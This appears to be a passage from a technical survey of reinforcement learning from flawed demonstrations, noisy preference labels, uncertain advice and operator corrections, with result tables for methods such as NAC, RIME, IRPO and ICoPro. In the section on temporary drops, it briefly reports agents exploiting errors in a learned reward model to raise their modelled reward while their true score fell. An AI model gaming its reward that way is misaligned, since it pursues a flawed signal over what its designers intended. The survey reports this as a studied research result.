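NAC drops the imitation loss and trains on demonstrations and its own experience with the same rule. It turns values into action probabilities with

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α), where V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / α),

and α controls how random the policy is. Ordinary Q-learning changes only the value of the action in the recording. NAC's policy update also subtracts the resulting change in V, which moves the other actions in the opposite direction.

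For example, suppose two actions have equal values, so each has a probability of 0.5. If the recorded action turns out better than its estimate, NAC raises its value by half a unit and lowers the other's by half a unit. If it turns out worse, NAC does the reverse. The learner therefore follows the demonstrations when it has no evidence against them and moves away from them after a bad result. This works only if the recordings include the rewards.

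To test the method, Gao and colleagues trained an agent to drive in Torcs, a racing game, and used it as the demonstrator. While it drove, they replaced 30%, 50% or 80% of its actions with the one it rated lowest. Each bad action affected where the car went next, so the recordings also contained the consequences of the errors. At 30%, performance dropped most for behaviour cloning and less for DQfD, while NAC still performed well. The results at 50% and 80% were similar.

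These corruptions are systematic, because the demonstrator makes the same worst choice whenever it errs in a given situation. At 80% corruption, the most common recorded action is the worst one, so cloning could not recover the right action however much data it had. An algorithm can still learn the right action from the rewards, which explains why one that uses them fully has such an advantage. Gao and colleagues present these results as learning curves without final scores. They describe how the three methods compare with each other, which leaves open whether any of them did worse than learning without demonstrations.

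Gao and colleagues also recorded three non-experts playing the game for three hours each. With these demonstrations, DQfD did better than NAC at first, but NAC soon overtook it, and cloning did much worse than both. They suggest that DQfD's imitation loss may have become harmful because the players drove imperfectly. It probably helped at the start, when the learner drove even worse than the players.

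### Demonstrations and preferences in Atari

The designers of these driving tests had the advantage of writing the reward themselves. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues started from DQfD but replaced the game's score with a reward model trained on comparisons between short clips. In most runs, a program chose the better clip using the true score. An expert game tester supplied the demonstrations. The researchers compared the full system with imitation alone and with preferences alone on nine games.

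The tester played some games far better than others, so the results are a natural test of how demonstration quality affects learning. The table shows average scores for the six games that also have published results for learning without demonstrations. The learners with and without demonstrations each received 6,800 preference labels. The one with demonstrations also received automatically created labels that ranked clips of the tester above clips from the agent's early attempts.

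| Game | Demonstrator | Preferences only | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

In Enduro, a racing game, adding demonstrations gave worse results than using preferences alone. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this to the tester's relatively poor play, though the agent still scored almost twice as much as the tester. In Breakout, the automatic labels did harm because the tester never used the best strategy, which is to tunnel through the wall of bricks and bounce the ball behind it. The labels trained the reward model to rate ordinary play above whatever the agent was trying.

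The tester also played Pong badly and never won a game, but the agent won by 19 points with or without the demonstrations. In Seaquest, excellent demonstrations did not help, so the demonstrator's score alone does not predict how demonstrations affect the agent. Demonstrations mattered most in games where random exploration rarely finds a reward. In two of these games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent made no progress from preferences alone.

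Private Eye was also the only game in which demonstrations plus preferences did worse than imitation alone. The demonstrations did not cause this, since they were good, with the tester averaging 72,415 points. Rewards in this game are so rare that most pairs of clips contain none, so comparing them provides little information. Training on the resulting reward model seriously damaged a policy that had started from good examples. Adding the automatic labels, which had hurt performance in Breakout, fixed the problem here because they trained the reward model to treat the tester's play as good.

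Ibarz and colleagues also tried phasing out the large-margin loss during training. This improved performance in Enduro but reduced it in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. A fixed schedule for phasing out demonstrations therefore helps only if the designer already knows that the demonstrations are poor.

### Early training on poor data

Poor demonstrations may also affect a network in ways that later training does not undo. Gong, Feng and colleagues (2024) call this primacy bias, the tendency to overfit to early or low-quality experience, in *Iterative Regularized Policy Optimization with Imperfect Demonstrations*. They studied the common procedure of cloning demonstrations and then applying reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The clone is the reference policy, so the penalty keeps the learner close to an imperfect demonstrator.

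They varied the weight of this penalty on several simulated tasks. The table gives results for a one-legged hopping robot and a fixed-wing aircraft that must reach a target orientation. The ± figures show the spread over five runs.

| Penalty weight | Hopper, total reward | Aircraft, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 1,673 ± 175 | 16.9% |
| 1 | 2,619 ± 209 | 16.4% |
| 0.1 | 2,642 ± 207 | 22.5% |
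| 0.01 | 2,047 ± 853 | 36.2% |
| 0.001 | 1,626 ± 771 | 38.3% |
| 0.0001 | – | 26.8% |

No single penalty weight suited both tasks. The aircraft learned almost nothing beyond its demonstrations when the penalty was strong. A weak penalty made the hopper unreliable, and its average fell slightly below that of imitation alone, though the difference is well within the spread.

Gong and colleagues also prove that the penalty limits how far the learner can improve on the clone. The gap in average reward per step is at most r_max × √(2H × KL), where r_max is the largest possible reward, H is the number of steps and KL is the average divergence between the two policies. This bound is loose for long tasks. With 100 steps and rewards between 0 and 1, it restricts the gap only if the divergence is below 0.005, so the measured results are stronger evidence than the theorem.

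Their remedy, iterative regularised policy optimisation (IRPO), improves the demonstrations themselves. It has four steps:

1. Clone the current demonstrations.
2. Improve the clone by reinforcement learning with the KL penalty.
3. Record the improved policy doing the task, and replace old demonstrations with better new ones.
4. Discard the policy and start again from the new demonstrations.

After two rounds, the aircraft succeeded in 54% of attempts, compared with 38% under the ordinary procedure, and the hopper scored 3,045, compared with 2,642. By the fourth round, the aircraft's success rate reached 72% with the best setting. The success rate from cloning alone had by then risen from 17% to 43%, which confirms that the recordings had become better training data. The best penalty weight also rose from 0.001 in the first round to 0.1 in later ones, since staying close to a good demonstrator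 limits performance less.

The best evidence for primacy bias comes from step 4, which replaces the improved policy with a fresh clone. When Gong and colleagues instead kept the policy and continued training it, the final success rate was lower, even though the fresh clone usually started out worse. Another of their experiments, in which they fine-tuned clones of better and worse demonstrations without a penalty, is less convincing. The clones of better demonstrations stayed ahead, but this could be because bad data did lasting damage to the others or because the better clones had a head start that longer training would have erased.

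Most of the aircraft demonstrations came from an automatic controller. With 613 human demonstrations, the success rate rose from 29% in the first round to 36% in the second. Each round requires a reward and a lot of simulated practice, so the method would be hard to use on a physical robot.

### Temporary drops and variation between runs

These older experiments mostly show lower performance or slower learning, and none shows a policy swinging repeatedly because of bad demonstrations. The large ± figures for the hopper under a weak penalty measure variation between runs, and the main Torcs curves from Gao and colleagues average ten runs, so neither can show oscillation within a run.

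Single drops in performance are better documented. When Gao and colleagues trained a network to imitate a driver and then switched to Q-learning, performance fell sharply before it recovered. The network's outputs reflected how likely the demonstrator was to take each action, but Q-learning treats them as predictions of future reward. This drop comes from the change of objective and can occur even with good demonstrations.

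Ibarz and colleagues saw something closer to oscillation, though they do not report a regular cycle. In some runs the agent exploited errors in the reward model, and this over-optimisation lowered its true score until new comparisons of its behaviour corrected the errors. This happened especially when some of the preference labels were wrong. When the researchers froze the reward model so that it could no longer learn from new comparisons, the agent kept exploiting such errors in three games, and its score stayed low.

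### Learning without a reward

The algorithms above find bad demonstrations by trying alternatives and collecting rewards. Newer methods try to correct errors from the recordings alone. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) introduced Counter-BC, which assumes that the demonstrators share one intention and that their mistakes obscure it. Counter-BC lets the learner replace each recorded action with any action within a distance Δ, and it favors a policy that is confident about its choice.

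Formally, let C be the set of actions within Δ of the recorded one, and let π̂ be the policy's probabilities rescaled to sum to 1 over C. The loss for each recorded moment is

−Σ π̂(a′|s) log π(a′|s), summed over the actions a′ in C.

The loss is low when the policy puts nearly all its probability on one action inside C, whether or not the person took that action. Suppose someone steers by 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4 at three neighbouring points on a gentle bend. Ordinary cloning trains the policy to reproduce the wobble. With Δ = 0.2, a steady 0.45 is close enough to all three, and neural networks tend to learn such smooth solutions.

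Twenty students provided demonstrations for three simulated tasks and for a robot arm playing air hockey. Sagheb and Losey also used existing recordings of six operators of varying skill moving a can with a robot arm. The table shows Counter-BC's improvement over ordinary cloning on the simulated tasks.

| Task | Improvement over cloning |
|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | 10% |
| Balancing a pole | 39% |
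| Car racing from camera images | 2,370% |
| Moving a can | 21% |

In the racing task, the cloned car scored about one twenty-fifth as much as the Counter-BC car, so the racing figure mainly reflects how badly cloning failed, rather than how well Counter-BC drove. In air hockey, each person controlled the arm for two recorded minutes and sometimes missed the puck. Over 50 rounds of training and testing per method, the arm hit the puck significantly more often with Counter-BC than with cloning.

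Sagheb and Losey also added artificial noise to the actions of a perfect demonstrator. With no noise, all the methods performed about equally, and Counter-BC's advantage generally grew as the noise increased. This advantage was less consistent when the demonstrator acted perfectly except for occasional random errors. The most common action was then the right one, so a rival method that favours the most common actions sometimes did better.

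If Δ is much larger than the demonstrators' errors, the policy becomes too simple and can do worse than ordinary cloning. Sagheb and Losey recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5 after rescaling the actions, but the designer has to judge how skilled the demonstrators are.

Conflicting demonstrations remain difficult for Counter-BC. Sagheb and Losey expect it to settle on one side of an obstacle when people pass on both sides, which would at least avoid a collision. But their policies output a single bell curve, and such a policy may not settle on either side. In the example with the box, Δ = 0.4 allows steering from −1.4 to −0.6 for one group and from 0.6 to 1.4 for the other. Even with this range, the loss for a single bell curve is lowest when the curve centres on 0.

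### Beating demonstrations that are merely good enough

Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, explain human error differently, as the result of satisficing, which means choosing something good enough instead of searching for the best. A novice may be content to land a simulated spacecraft without crashing, even if the landing is slow and jerky. Their method, MinSubFI, is therefore designed to outperform each demonstration on every measure of cost, such as distance from the landing pad and speed of rotation.

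For each cost k, the learner pays a penalty of

max(0, α_k × (learner's cost − demonstrator's cost) + 1).

With α = 1 and a demonstrated landing 3 metres off target, a learner that lands 2.5 metres off still receives a penalty of 0.5, and one that lands 2 metres off receives none. Once the learner beats a demonstration on some cost by a large enough margin, that demonstration no longer influences training on that cost. Bad demonstrations are easy to beat, so they drop out first, and nobody has to label them. However, the designer must usually choose costs for which less is always better.

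On the lunar lander game, non-expert players averaged 173 points, with individual attempts scoring between −419 and 303. The online version of MinSubFI, which trains in the simulator, scored 193. Behaviour cloning scored −75, and four other established methods scored between −197 and −569. MinSubFI's other four versions also scored below the players' average, from 6 down to −487. The lowest of these scores came from a version that learned its own costs from rankings of the demonstrations. The methods' scores are averages over only three training runs.

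The methods learned better from artificial demonstrations. These came from a partly trained agent and averaged 113 points, less than the human ones, yet behaviour cloning scored 164 with them, and four of the five versions of MinSubFI scored above 260. A higher average score therefore does not make demonstrations easier to learn from. Shah and colleagues note that human demonstrations often mix several styles and have irregular errors, which could explain the gap. The human test also used a version of the game with continuous controls, which may also have added difficulty.

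The researchers also sorted the artificial demonstrations by score and removed the best or worst 10% to 40%. As the remaining data got worse, MinSubFI's performance generally dropped less than that of T-REX, a method that learns a reward from ranked demonstrations. This was not the case on a simulated running robot, where T-REX did exceptionally well.

### Good and bad parts of one demonstration

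A demonstration can be excellent for most of its length and poor in one place. LOPAL, the method of Heidersberger and colleagues, therefore scores the quality of each moment separately. A moment receives a penalty if, for example, the car is off the track. Its quality is 1 minus the average penalty over a short window, so two penalised moments in a window of seven give a quality of about 0.71.

LOPAL fits a joint statistical model of position, progress along the route and quality. To produce a movement, it uses the model to compute the position associated with high quality at each point along the route, so it can follow one person's demonstration through the first bend and another's through the second. Where nobody did well, it draws a straight line between the nearest good stretches. It can also slow down there and prompt the operator for a correction.

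In the driving game, all 15 recorded drives left the track. Heidersberger and colleagues ran 50 sessions, adding the drives one at a time in random order. LOPAL's route incurred significantly fewer penalties than a route from the same type of model without quality scores. Just deleting the penalised moments also reduced penalties significantly, so much of the benefit came from knowing where the errors were. The straight-line repair reduced penalties further when only one or two drives were available.

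Quality labels backfired in one rival method, which classifies each whole demonstration as a success or a failure and moves away from the failures. Since every drive had at least one error, the method treated all 15 as failures. It learned to avoid the good stretches too and collected more penalties than the drives themselves. Reinforcement learning with the drives in its replay buffer eventually drove without penalties, but it needed about 430 extra practice episodes.

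A robot arm then traced a copper pipe with a probe, and losing contact counted as an error. On six sets of four demonstrations, LOPAL improved the share of the pipe traced without error by up to 27.31% on average over the model without quality scores. In a comparison of teaching methods, eight participants reported less physical effort with LOPAL than when guiding the arm through the whole task. Both tasks have a sensor or a rule that detects errors as they happen. A robot learning to fold towels would have no such signal, so someone would need to mark the flawed parts of each demonstration by hand.

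### Bad data with the right label

Poor behaviour can be useful training data if it is labelled as poor. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a method called SDP. They collected 50,000 moments from simulated robots that moved at random and labelled each with the lowest possible reward. They trained a reward model on this data before any person or simulated teacher gave feedback. They also added the data to the learner's replay buffer, then had the learner practise briefly so that its first clips for comparison would show new behaviour.

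Some of those labels are wrong, since a robot moving at random occasionally makes a good move. But such moves are rare, so the errors are small, and the teacher doesn't have to give feedback to show that random movement is bad. Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to four algorithms that learn from preferences and tested each on nine walking and manipulation tasks, with a program as the teacher. In 23 of the 36 combinations, SDP significantly improved either the final result or the speed of learning. It never made either significantly worse, though with five runs per test a small loss could have gone unnoticed.

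The random data contained no human demonstrations, and a single label is safe for it because its quality is uniformly low. Fifteen drives that each leave the track once are mostly good driving, so giving every moment the lowest reward would teach the reward model to undervalue the good stretches.

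## Experiments with simulated teachers who make mistakes

Muslimani and Taylor used a program as the teacher, which is common in research on learning from preferences. A simulated teacher looks up the true reward of two clips and picks the better one, so it can answer thousands of questions in seconds. Researchers can't look up a person's true reward function, but with a simulated teacher they know exactly which labels are wrong and can score the trained policy on the true reward. They can also repeat an experiment with 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels wrong. However, the errors follow a rule the researchers chose, and a method that copes with that rule may still fail with people.

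### B-Pref's teachers

Much of the earlier work simulated a teacher who never errs. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, replaced it with a program that can err in several ways. For each pair of clips, the program takes these steps:

1. It skips the question if neither clip earns enough reward to be worth comparing.
2. It declares a tie if the two rewards are close.
3. Otherwise it prefers clip A with probability sigmoid(β × (R_A − R_B)), where R is a clip's total reward.
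4. It reverses the choice with probability ε.

Here β measures rationality and is unrelated to the KL penalty. At β = 0 the program chooses between the clips at random, and at a very large β it always picks the better one. To imitate short-sightedness, the program can also multiply each step's reward by γ once for every step that follows it. With γ = 0.9, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry 65% of the weight.

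Lee and colleagues tested one flaw at a time. Their stochastic teacher has β = 1, and their mistaken teacher is perfect except that it reverses 10% of its answers. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) points out that these teachers make different kinds of mistakes. The stochastic teacher follows the Bradley–Terry model and errs mainly on close comparisons, while the mistaken teacher is just as likely to err on easy ones.

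PEBBLE, the algorithm that did best in most of these tests, begins by exploring unfamiliar states so that the teacher has something to compare in the first clips. It also recalculates the reward of all stored experience whenever the reward model changes, because outdated rewards can make learning unstable. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports PEBBLE's average scores over five runs with most of these teachers. Walker and Quadruped are simulated walking robots with a maximum score of 1,000. The other two tasks use a robot arm, and their scores are success rates.

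| Task | Perfect | Declares ties | Skips | Short-sighted | 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 877 | 931 | 904 | 763 | 749 |
| Quadruped | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 | 292 |
| Button press | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 93% |
| Hammer | 37% | 53% | 55% | 48% | 37% |

On Quadruped, 10% wrong labels cut the score by more than half, while ties and skips raised it. Lee and colleagues also found ties and skips more useful than perfect labels on this task. A likely reason is that a perfect teacher must pick a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, and training then exaggerates the small difference. The hammer scores vary too much between runs (±45 points with perfect labels) to support any comparison.

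The loss on Quadruped is larger than the theory of random errors would suggest. Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that a learner that corrects for a 20% error rate needs 2.8 times as much data. PEBBLE makes no such correction, and doubling its labels at that error rate raised its score only from 171 to 212. Its reward model may have memorised some of the wrong labels instead of averaging them out.

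### How RIME filters labels

Cheng and colleagues designed RIME to remove such labels. It relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. A label that conflicts strongly with the reward model's prediction is therefore more likely to be wrong. For each label, RIME calculates −ln p, where p is the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded choice. It then does one of three things:

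- It keeps the label if −ln p is below a lower threshold.
- It reverses the label if −ln p is above 6.9, which means that the model gave the recorded choice less than one chance in a thousand.
- It leaves the label out of the current update if −ln p falls in between.

The lower threshold is

−ln ρ + ρ/2 + k × s,

where ρ is the largest loss among the labels used in the last update, s is the standard deviation of −ln p, and k falls from 3 to 1 during training. The first two terms come from a simple argument. Suppose no correct label has a loss above ρ = 0.5. The model then gives every correct choice a probability of at least e^(−0.5), or 0.607, which leaves at most 0.393 for the wrong choice. A wrong label must therefore have a loss of at least −ln 0.393 = 0.93, and the first two terms approximate this as 0.94.

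The last term adds tolerance because an improving learner produces unfamiliar clips, and correct labels for them can look wrong. With s = 0.4, RIME at first keeps any label the model gives at least a 12% chance, and later requires 26%. On Walker with 30% wrong labels, this moving threshold scored 741, compared with 468 for the best of five fixed thresholds.

RIME's filter is vulnerable to early mistakes because ρ comes from labels the filter has already accepted. If it accepts wrong labels early, the reward model learns from them and later rates similar errors as plausible. RIME therefore needs a reward model that is useful from the start. PEBBLE discards its critic after exploration and starts again with an untrained reward model, and its performance drops sharply at this point when labels are noisy. RIME trains the reward model during exploration to predict how unfamiliar each state is,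 then keeps both the critic and the reward model. This makes the drop smaller and the recovery faster.

On Walker with 30% wrong labels, the filter alone raised PEBBLE's score from 431 to 457 and the warm start alone raised it to 483, but together they raised it to 741. The warm start mattered less on the button task, which had twenty times as many labels. The filter alone raised the success rate there from 22% to 65%.

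### Results at each error rate

The next table compares the two methods with the same number of labels at every error rate.

| Task | Labels | Method | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 | PEBBLE | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| | | RIME | 909 | 806 | 493 |
| Quadruped | 2,000 | PEBBLE | 292 | 171 | 125 |
| | | RIME | 484 | 400 | 117 |
| Button press | 10,000 | PEBBLE | 93% | 22% | 18% |
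| | | RIME | 99.9% | 92% | 39% |
| Hammer | 20,000 | PEBBLE | 37% | 20% | 16% |
| | | RIME | 47% | 41% | 2% |

RIME's advantage was largest when the teacher's error rate was 20%. At 30%, it did no better than PEBBLE on Quadruped and did worse on the hammer task, so a filter can hurt when it has too few good labels to learn from. Doubling the number of labels at the 30% error rate raised RIME's return on Quadruped to 301 and its success rate on the button task to 80%.

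More labels helped much less at higher error rates. On Walker with 45% wrong labels, RIME scored 164 with 1,000 labels and 313 with 10,000. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, it still scored 217 with 10,000 labels, so most of the 313 probably did not come from the teacher. Cheng and colleagues count RIME's results at 45% on Walker and at 40% on Cheetah, a running task, as failures. Chowdhury and colleagues' formula implies that learning with 45% wrong labels requires 100 times as much data as learning with clean labels, so a tenfold increase may have been too small.

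A simpler filter, adaptive denoising training, came close to RIME on some tasks. It drops the labels with the largest losses, gradually increasing the share dropped to at most 30% of labels. With 30% wrong labels, it scored 295 on Quadruped and 74% on the button task, compared with 301 and 80% for RIME. It was well behind on Walker and the hammer task.

Cheng and colleagues also tried RIME with five students who knew nothing about robotics. They told the students only that a simulated one-legged robot should learn backflips. Each student labelled 100 pairs per algorithm without knowing which algorithm had produced them. Nearly 40% of the labels contradicted a reward function that experts had written for the task. RIME still learned consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

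That result is surprising because 1,000 labels with 40% random errors were not enough on Cheetah. The tasks differ, but the students may also have erred mostly on close comparisons, where mistakes do less damage than random reversals. Some of their choices may not have been errors, since a student can prefer a different style of backflip from the one the experts had in mind.

### Later comparisons with RIME

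*TREND* (2025) trains three reward models that select clean labels for one another, and adds expert demonstrations. Cross-checking may avoid RIME's circularity, since one model may still reject a wrong label that another has memorised. On three robot-arm tasks with high error rates, the baselines averaged half of TREND's success rate or failed completely. TREND also beat versions of RIME and PEBBLE that received the same demonstrations, so the demonstrations alone do not explain its lead.

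*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested methods on labels whose chance of being wrong depends on the behaviour in the clips. RIME was not consistently the best method in 94% of cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. With one type of error at rates of 30% and 40%, it could do worse than algorithms with no filter. If a teacher always misjudges the same kind of movement, the reward model can learn the mistake as a general pattern, and the wrong labels no longer stand out as exceptions. The study also found this kind of error in labels from vision-language models, which some researchers now use in place of people.

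*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) introduces SARA, a method that learns a joint summary of all the preferred clips and rewards behaviour that resembles it. Because SARA doesn't fit scores to individual pairs, a single wrong label has less influence. Its results were stable from 0% to 20% wrong labels, while the performance of some rival methods fell by up to 73% on some datasets. At 40% wrong labels, every method got worse.

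### Correct advice with low certainty

A teacher can also give correct advice without being sure of it. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (Dagenais and David, 2025) studies this for model transformations, which are rule-based edits to software designs. The test task is a 12-by-12 grid in which a fifth of the cells are holes. The agent has 10,000 attempts and earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for anything else, so its total reward is the number of successful attempts.

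Before training, an advisor marks cells from −2 (harmful) to +2 (beneficial). Coverage is the share of cells marked. Each opinion divides its weight among belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, so that b + d + u = 1. A mark of −2 gives b = 0 and d = 1 − u. A higher u weakens the advice without making it wrong.

The system merges this opinion with the agent's own probability of moving to the cell, using

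merged belief = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁ + b₁b₂) / (1 − b₁d₂ − b₂d₁).

An untrained agent next to a hole steps into it with probability 0.25, so its belief in that move is b₁ = 0.25, its disbelief is d₁ = 0.75 and its uncertainty is u₁ = 0. If the advisor marks the hole −2 with uncertainty u = 0.8, the merged belief is 0.2/0.95 = 0.21. The system then rescales the probabilities of the four moves to add up to 100%, which gives a 22% chance of stepping into the hole. That chance is 8% with u = 0.2 and 0% with u = 0.

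The baseline is the same agent without advice, which averaged 698 successes. An "oracle" program that knew the whole grid gave advice on either all the cells or only the holes and the goal. In the other two columns, one of the researchers, who also knew the whole grid, gave the advice. The researchers set the uncertainty artificially in every case.

| Uncertainty | Oracle, 100% of cells | Oracle, 20% of cells | Person, 10% of cells | Person, 5% of cells |
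|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 9,915 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 9,686 | 8,949 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 7,974 | 5,216 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 5,094 | 2,178 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,503 | 524 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

In the table, only the oracle with 20% coverage and an uncertainty of 0.8 falls below the baseline. Coverage helps explain why the first column stays above it. The goal is at least 22 moves from the start, and advice on every cell can influence all of those moves. If it made each right move 10% more likely, a full 22-move route would be about eight times as likely. Advice on holes and the goal affects only the moves next to them.

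That explains a smaller benefit, but not a loss, since even weak advice makes the agent slightly less likely to step into a hole. The loss may be due to chance. Each average covers 30 runs, and 30 runs of a randomly moving agent reached the goal only once in 300,000 attempts. An agent that never reaches the goal receives no reward, while one that finds it early can succeed thousands of times. Averages of 698 and 524 mean totals of about 20,950 and 15,700 successes, which three and two lucky runs could produce, respectively. Dagenais and David also report that differences from the unadvised agent were not statistically significant at an uncertainty of 0.6 or more. The below-baseline average of 524 is therefore weak evidence that uncertain advice does harm.

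### Late, missing and interrupted feedback

In preference learning, the program can wait for an answer, but a person watching a moving robot responds late, misses some of its actions and eventually leaves. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) simulated all three problems in small grid games. The simulated observer gave +1 when the agent moved closer to its target and −1 otherwise. This feedback arrived immediately 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time.

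They compared four algorithms. DQN, a standard method, learned only from the game's reward, and a second version added the observer's feedback to that reward. Deep TAMER learned only from the feedback. Their own algorithm, DQN-TAMER, learns two separate estimates and chooses the action with the highest value of

α_q × Q(s, a) + α_h × H(s, a),

where Q predicts future reward from the game and H predicts the observer's feedback. The weight α_h shrinks by 0.01% at every step, so it halves about every 6,900 steps. DQN-TAMER also spreads each piece of feedback over the last few actions, because it cannot know which one the observer meant.

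Adding accurate feedback to the reward gave better results than plain DQN when the feedback was immediate, but about the same results when it came one or two steps late. Less frequent feedback slowed every algorithm that used it and hurt Deep TAMER most. When the observer left after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER continued to learn from the game.

The fading weight also limits the effect of systematic errors. The observer ignores walls when it measures distance, so it punishes a necessary detour every time. An agent that relied on this feedback forever could get stuck behind a wall, but DQN-TAMER eventually follows the game's reward. Arakawa and colleagues also trained a small robot car in a real maze, using a camera to read a person's facial expressions as feedback. The car learned the maze even though the software misread about 15% of the expressions, but the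 researchers report no error-free run for comparison.

### Imperfect corrections and imperfect rewards

DQN-TAMER can safely phase out its teacher because the game's reward is correct. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) do not assume a correct reward. Their learner receives a proxy reward that only roughly describes the task, and occasional corrections from a labeller who may also be wrong. The researchers expect the two signals to fail in different situations, so each can compensate for some of the other's errors.

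The ICoPro algorithm repeats three phases. First, the agent plays, and the labeller names a better action for one moment in each of several short segments. Next, the agent trains on all the corrections so far with the same large-margin loss as DQfD. Finally, it trains on the proxy reward while keeping that loss. In this last phase, ICoPro also uses the highest-valued actions from a slightly older copy of its network as labels for moments that nobody corrected, which keeps the policy from changing abruptly.

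In the Atari tests, the simulated labeller was another trained agent that corrected at most 1% of the moments. The table gives average scores for four of the games. The corrections-only method, HG-DAgger, used the larger set of corrections.

| Game | Labeller | Proxy reward only | Corrections only | ICoPro, more corrections | ICoPro, fewer corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 66 | 2 | 25 | 62 | 61 |
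| Seaquest | 1,072 | 707 | 790 | 1,275 | 1,167 |
| Frostbite | 5,648 | 2,766 | 3,207 | 4,818 | 3,368 |
| Hero | 26,866 | 19,414 | 13,259 | 23,344 | 17,863 |

With more corrections, ICoPro beat learning from corrections alone and from the proxy reward alone in all four games, and it beat its labeller in Seaquest. With fewer corrections, it did worse in Hero than learning without human input. The way an algorithm uses corrections can matter more than their number. PVP, a rival method, trains the values of corrected actions towards fixed numbers. It scored only 7,729 in Hero, even when combined with the proxy reward and given the larger set of corrections.

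Jiang and colleagues then replaced some corrections with random actions. ICoPro's performance held up when fewer than 25% were random. At 50%, its performance dropped, but it still clearly outperformed the half-random labeller. In a small test with real people and fewer than 500 corrections, the agent rescued an average of 3.2 divers per game of Seaquest, compared with 2.1 for imitation alone. The proxy reward did not properly reward rescues, so the people's corrections supplied information it lacked.

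### What simulated errors leave out

Simulated teachers usually make mistakes independently, whereas human raters may share a bias that adding more raters does not remove. If five raters each have an independent 20% chance of error, their majority vote is wrong only about 6% of the time. A method tested on such errors can therefore seem to benefit from extra raters far more than it would in practice.

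*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) checked two sets of human comparisons of a simulated robot hand and found that 60% and 55% of the labels contradicted the task's reward. Careless labelling would produce an error rate of about 50%, so the raters may have judged something other than the reward, such as how natural the movement looked. The researchers imitated this noise on another task by reversing labels at random. But a policy learns nothing from labels with 50% random errors, whereas it learns a different goal from labels that consistently favour natural movement.

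B-Pref's mistaken teacher also has the same error rate throughout training. If a person's error rate instead climbed from 5% to 35% as they tired over a long session, the average would still be 20%, but the worst labels would arrive when the policy is at its best and the remaining differences are small. RIME becomes stricter over time, which might help, but Cheng and colleagues did not test it on a rising error rate.

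*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts B-Pref's simulated teachers to rate single clips, and makes them skip clips at random instead of when a clip is uninformative. In B-Pref itself, the thresholds for skips and ties rise with the policy's average reward, but the teachers' order of preference never changes, unlike the ratings from the people who trained MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual dog.

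## Experiments with people correcting robots

Unlike a simulated teacher, an operator supervising a real robot has to notice a problem, judge whether it is serious, take the controls and steer while the arm keeps moving. The operator can make a mistake at any of these steps.

In live training, the robot attempts a task repeatedly while an algorithm updates its policy, and the operator takes over when an attempt goes badly. The algorithm can train the robot to copy the operator's steering, on the assumption that the operator acted well, or it can treat the takeover as a sign that the robot's preceding actions were bad. An operator who steers badly but notices trouble early is therefore still useful for the second method, while a skilled operator who reacts late is more useful for the first.

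### What HIL-SERL and RLIF assume

HG-DAgger only copies the corrections, while ICoPro copies them and also learns from a proxy reward. HIL-SERL uses them differently. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) began each task with 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then practised, and an operator took over with a 3D mouse when necessary.

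HIL-SERL has no imitation loss. Its critic learns from later successes and failures whether a correction was good, so the operator need not steer perfectly, but must often bring the robot to positions from which it can succeed. The method does not use the moment of takeover as a training signal.

HIL-SERL reached near-perfect success on almost all of its tasks, including fitting a timing belt and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Policies trained to imitate the same amount of human data succeeded about half as often on average, and the HIL-SERL policies worked 1.8 times as fast.

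*RLIF* (2023) instead treats the takeover itself as a warning. The algorithm gives a reward of −1 to the robot's last action before a takeover and 0 to everything else, so it needs no task reward and no expert steering. The critic also lowers the value of earlier actions. With γ = 0.97, an action ten steps before the penalised one gets a value of −0.74, which helps if the real mistake happened a second before the operator reacted. But the harmless actions in between get even lower values. Over many attempts, these errors average out only if takeovers follow bad actions more often than good ones.

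Rewarding the operator's actions can also encourage the mistakes that prompt them. *Q-OIL* gives each human action a bonus so that the robot explores similar actions. If a single critic learned from this bonus, it would also assign value to a mistake that reliably led the operator to take over. With a bonus of 1 and γ = 0.97, the mistake's value would rise by 0.97. Q-OIL therefore trains one critic on the task reward alone and a second that adds the bonus to the current step but takes all future value from the first, so the bonus raises the value of the correction but not of the mistake before it. In simulation and on real robots, this method's success rate was 10–50% higher than competing methods'.

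### When people take over

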